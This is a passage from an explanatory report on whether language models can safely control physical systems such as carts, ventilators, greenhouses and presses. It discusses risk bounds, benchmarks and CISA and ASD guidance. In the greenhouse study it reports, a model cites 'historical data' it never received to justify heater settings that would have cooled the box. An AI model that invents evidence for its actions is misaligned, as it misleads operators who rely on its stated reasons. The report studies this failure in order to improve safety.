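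The cart can stop safely, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a patient on a ventilator may die within minutes if the machine stops. The fallback for such systems has to keep them running, and switching to it carries its own risk. Suppose a language model chooses a ventilator's settings, and on 1 day in 10,000 it chooses one that would seriously harm the patient. A filter catches nine out of ten of these settings, but it also trips needlessly on 1 day in 50. Each trip switches the ventilator to a backup mode, and 1 switch in 100 harms the patient. The needless trips alone cause harm on 2 days in 10,000, twice as often as the model would without a filter. The filter reduces harm overall only if it trips needlessly on fewer than about 1 day in 110.

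A bounded system can also do worse than the people or machines it replaces. A filter that acts only every 2 seconds has to limit the cart to 0.9 m/s when it is 2 m from the barrier. If that makes deliveries so slow that workers start carrying heavy loads by hand, they may injure their backs more often than a faster cart would have injured anyone, even though the slow cart's own safety record is perfect.

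### How much risk is tolerable?

Safety regulators have long accepted that some risk of disaster will remain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three bands. As a guide, it treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It treats a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a risk is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

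Suppose the cart's track crosses a walkway, and each year the cart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a worker there. An automatic gate would reduce that to 1 in 100,000. If the company values preventing a death at $10 million, the gate is worth

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × $10 million = $900 a year

An ordinary comparison of expected costs would reject a gate that costs $2,000 a year. Under the British rule, the company would probably have to install it, because a cost about twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. It would probably not have to spend $200,000 a year on the same improvement. Either way, the company is allowed to keep running the cart despite the small remaining chance of a death.

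The rule therefore sets an upper limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Below that limit, expected costs and benefits matter, with extra weight on safety.

### A bound first, then the average

The same idea gives a two-step rule for choosing a language model. The first step is to set a bound suited to the severity of the worst outcome, and the second is to choose the model with the best average performance among those that meet it. A model whose mistakes could crush someone's hand would have to meet a strict failure-rate target, while one whose mistakes could only make an office uncomfortable might need only a range check.

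The rule works well on the two models compared earlier, A with its constant 1.5 m overshoot and B with its rare 10 m one. Without a filter, only A keeps the cart off the barrier, so the first step rules B out. If the team installs a filter that reliably brakes in time, neither model can cause a collision and both pass. B is then the better choice because it nearly always stops at the loading mark, while A never does. B's large errors are as frequent as before, but the filter limits their harm enough for average performance to be the right measure.

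CISA and its partners describe a fictional assessment that follows a similar order. A company considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system must first meet safety and security requirements, including a low rate of false alarms. The measures of success are then all averages or totals, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The main risk in the assessment is replacing equipment too early, which would waste money but not injure anyone.

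The average in the second step has to include the expected cost of the collisions that the first step still allows. Suppose the limit is one collision in 100 years. Model C would cause one in 110 years and Model D one in 10,000 years, but C moves 2% more goods. Both models meet the limit, so if average performance means only goods moved, the two-step rule picks C. But the rule of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable requires judging whether 2% more goods is worth about 90 times as many collisions.

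### A forgiving greenhouse

Du and Chan accept that a language model can control a physical system directly, but only in rare cases where the system is slow and tolerates delay, and with no guarantees. Their example is a greenhouse study, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*. The greenhouse is a clear acrylic box about half a metre wide, with a live plant, a 100-watt heater and fans. OpenAI's GPT-4o set the heater's power and turned the fans on or off. Some versions also had access to records of earlier experiments or a program that predicted the temperature.

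Rasheed and colleagues compared the versions by mean temperature error and by heater and fan use. All of them followed the target temperature when they were not told to save energy, and none was best on both measures. When told to use the fans as little as possible, the versions with a prediction program used them less but fell further behind when the target dropped, because the fans do most of the cooling.

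One failure would be alarming in a more dangerous system. The box was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31 °C. The model tried to look up an earlier experiment, but the data never arrived. It still set the heater to 75%, turned on the fans and cited "historical data" as its reason. At the rated power and airflow, these settings would hold the box only about 3 °C above the 22.6 °C room, so they would have cooled the box instead of warming it. Rasheed and colleagues suggest blocking any action for which the model has retrieved no evidence, and leave hard safety checks to future work.

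The plant can survive such mistakes because the box changes temperature slowly. About ten minutes of full heating would warm it from 27 °C to between 29 and 30 °C, according to two of the study's prediction programs. If a model were exact 999 times out of 1,000 and chose full heating once, the box would warm by only 0.2 to 0.3 °C in a minute, and the next decision could correct it. For the cart, one bad target in 1,000 causes a collision with the barrier about 1.4 seconds later.

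Averages also reveal persistent mistakes in a system that changes slowly before they do much damage. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, which used a similar box, Qwen-3 14B had a mean error of 0.086 °C. Mistral 7B's mean error rose to 6.5 °C when the prompt told it to use the heater sparingly, because it almost stopped heating and tried to warm the box with the fan. Anyone comparing mean errors would reject it after one six-hour test. A cheap thermal cut-out would still be sensible, since a heater stuck on for hours could kill the plant or start a fire.

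Mistakes in a greenhouse are harder to correct over a whole season. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) simulates a year in a greenhouse with four compartments, where each crop takes 180 days. An agent chooses the temperatures, lighting and ventilation when it plants a crop, and afterwards can only let the crop grow or destroy it. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of settings, which the benchmark scores in weather the agent has not seen. The table gives the average profit margin per crop across 48 simulated sites, before fixed costs that the simulation leaves out.

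| Method | Average margin per m² |
|---|---|
| Numerical optimiser | €33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | €29.62 |
| Standard grower setting, no experiments | €29.34 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | €28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | €28.02 |

The three language models, all low-cost, did about as well as the standard setting. The optimiser had an advantage over them because it started from that setting. Access to measurements during the season did not improve any method's result, and the language models never used the readings to change what they planted. An opportunity to intervene is therefore of little use if the system does not act on what it measures.

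A destroyed crop is irreversible by any ordinary standard, since nobody can regrow it in time for the same harvest. Yet a grower could reasonably choose the optimiser on its average margin alone, because later crops can earn back the money lost, unless one lost crop would bankrupt the grower. Du and Chan's argument from irreversibility therefore also requires that the loss be too severe for later gains to make up for it.

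### When no candidate passes

The two-step rule selects nothing if every candidate fails the first step. For example, no practical test could show that a language model meets the cart's yearly target. The team can then redesign the system until something passes, such as by adding a filter or a fence, or by running the cart more slowly. If that is impossible, rejecting every candidate means keeping whatever is in use now, which may be worse.

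Suppose workers clear 20,000 jams a year from a press by hand, and 1 jam in 10,000 causes a serious injury, or about two injuries a year. A robot that uses a language model clears 100,000 jams in realistic trials without injuring anyone. By the rule of three, its injury rate is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, or at most 0.6 injuries a year. If the company has set a limit of 1 in a million, the robot fails the first step. Showing that it meets the limit would take about 3 million jams without an injury, or 150 years' worth, and workers would meanwhile still suffer about two injuries a year.

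A sensible company would relax the limit here and require the upper bound on the robot's injury rate to be clearly below the rate under the current practice. It would still have to keep reducing the risk where reasonably practicable. It should also consider a simpler solution, such as a switch that cuts the power before anyone reaches into the press. CISA and its partners likewise advise owners to check whether an established technology would work before they use AI.

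Comparing average injury rates can still mislead, because robots that run the same model could all fail at once, by accident or under attack. The company could limit the damage by starting with a few presses and keeping the robots' controls off outside networks.

### What official guidance recommends

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They give no failure rate at which that advice would change, but they accept other uses. The guidance describes language models as typically working in business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models as working closer to the machinery.

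The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds or independent sensors that prompt a person to intervene. This advice suits a building whose settings change every hour better than it suits the cart.

The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and they want owners to set thresholds for switching. An AI system should fail without disrupting critical operations, which suits the ventilator better than an automatic shutdown. Manual control is a good fallback only if operators stay in practice, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment without it. Switching the ventilator to manual control could therefore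 become more dangerous over the years, even if the software never changed.

The document states that all actions under it are voluntary, though existing laws still apply.

Later guidance from some of the same agencies is just as cautious. On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), whose lead author is the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The guidance covers AI agents in ordinary IT systems, although its readers include operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency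 gains". This is close to Du and Chan's position, but the agencies present it as a policy for an immature technology. In July 2026, ASD's advice on cyber defence allowed for giving agents more autonomy after starting with lower-risk uses (ASD, 2026). In August, ASD again told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks with a person in the loop.

Functional-safety standards, which cover the parts of a machine that prevent accidents, leave more room for AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. A newer series of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, also covers both. The series applies to AI in general, so it could help engineers assess a small network that detects hands near a press, without implying that a language model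 could do the same job. Its third part, which gives example applications, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.
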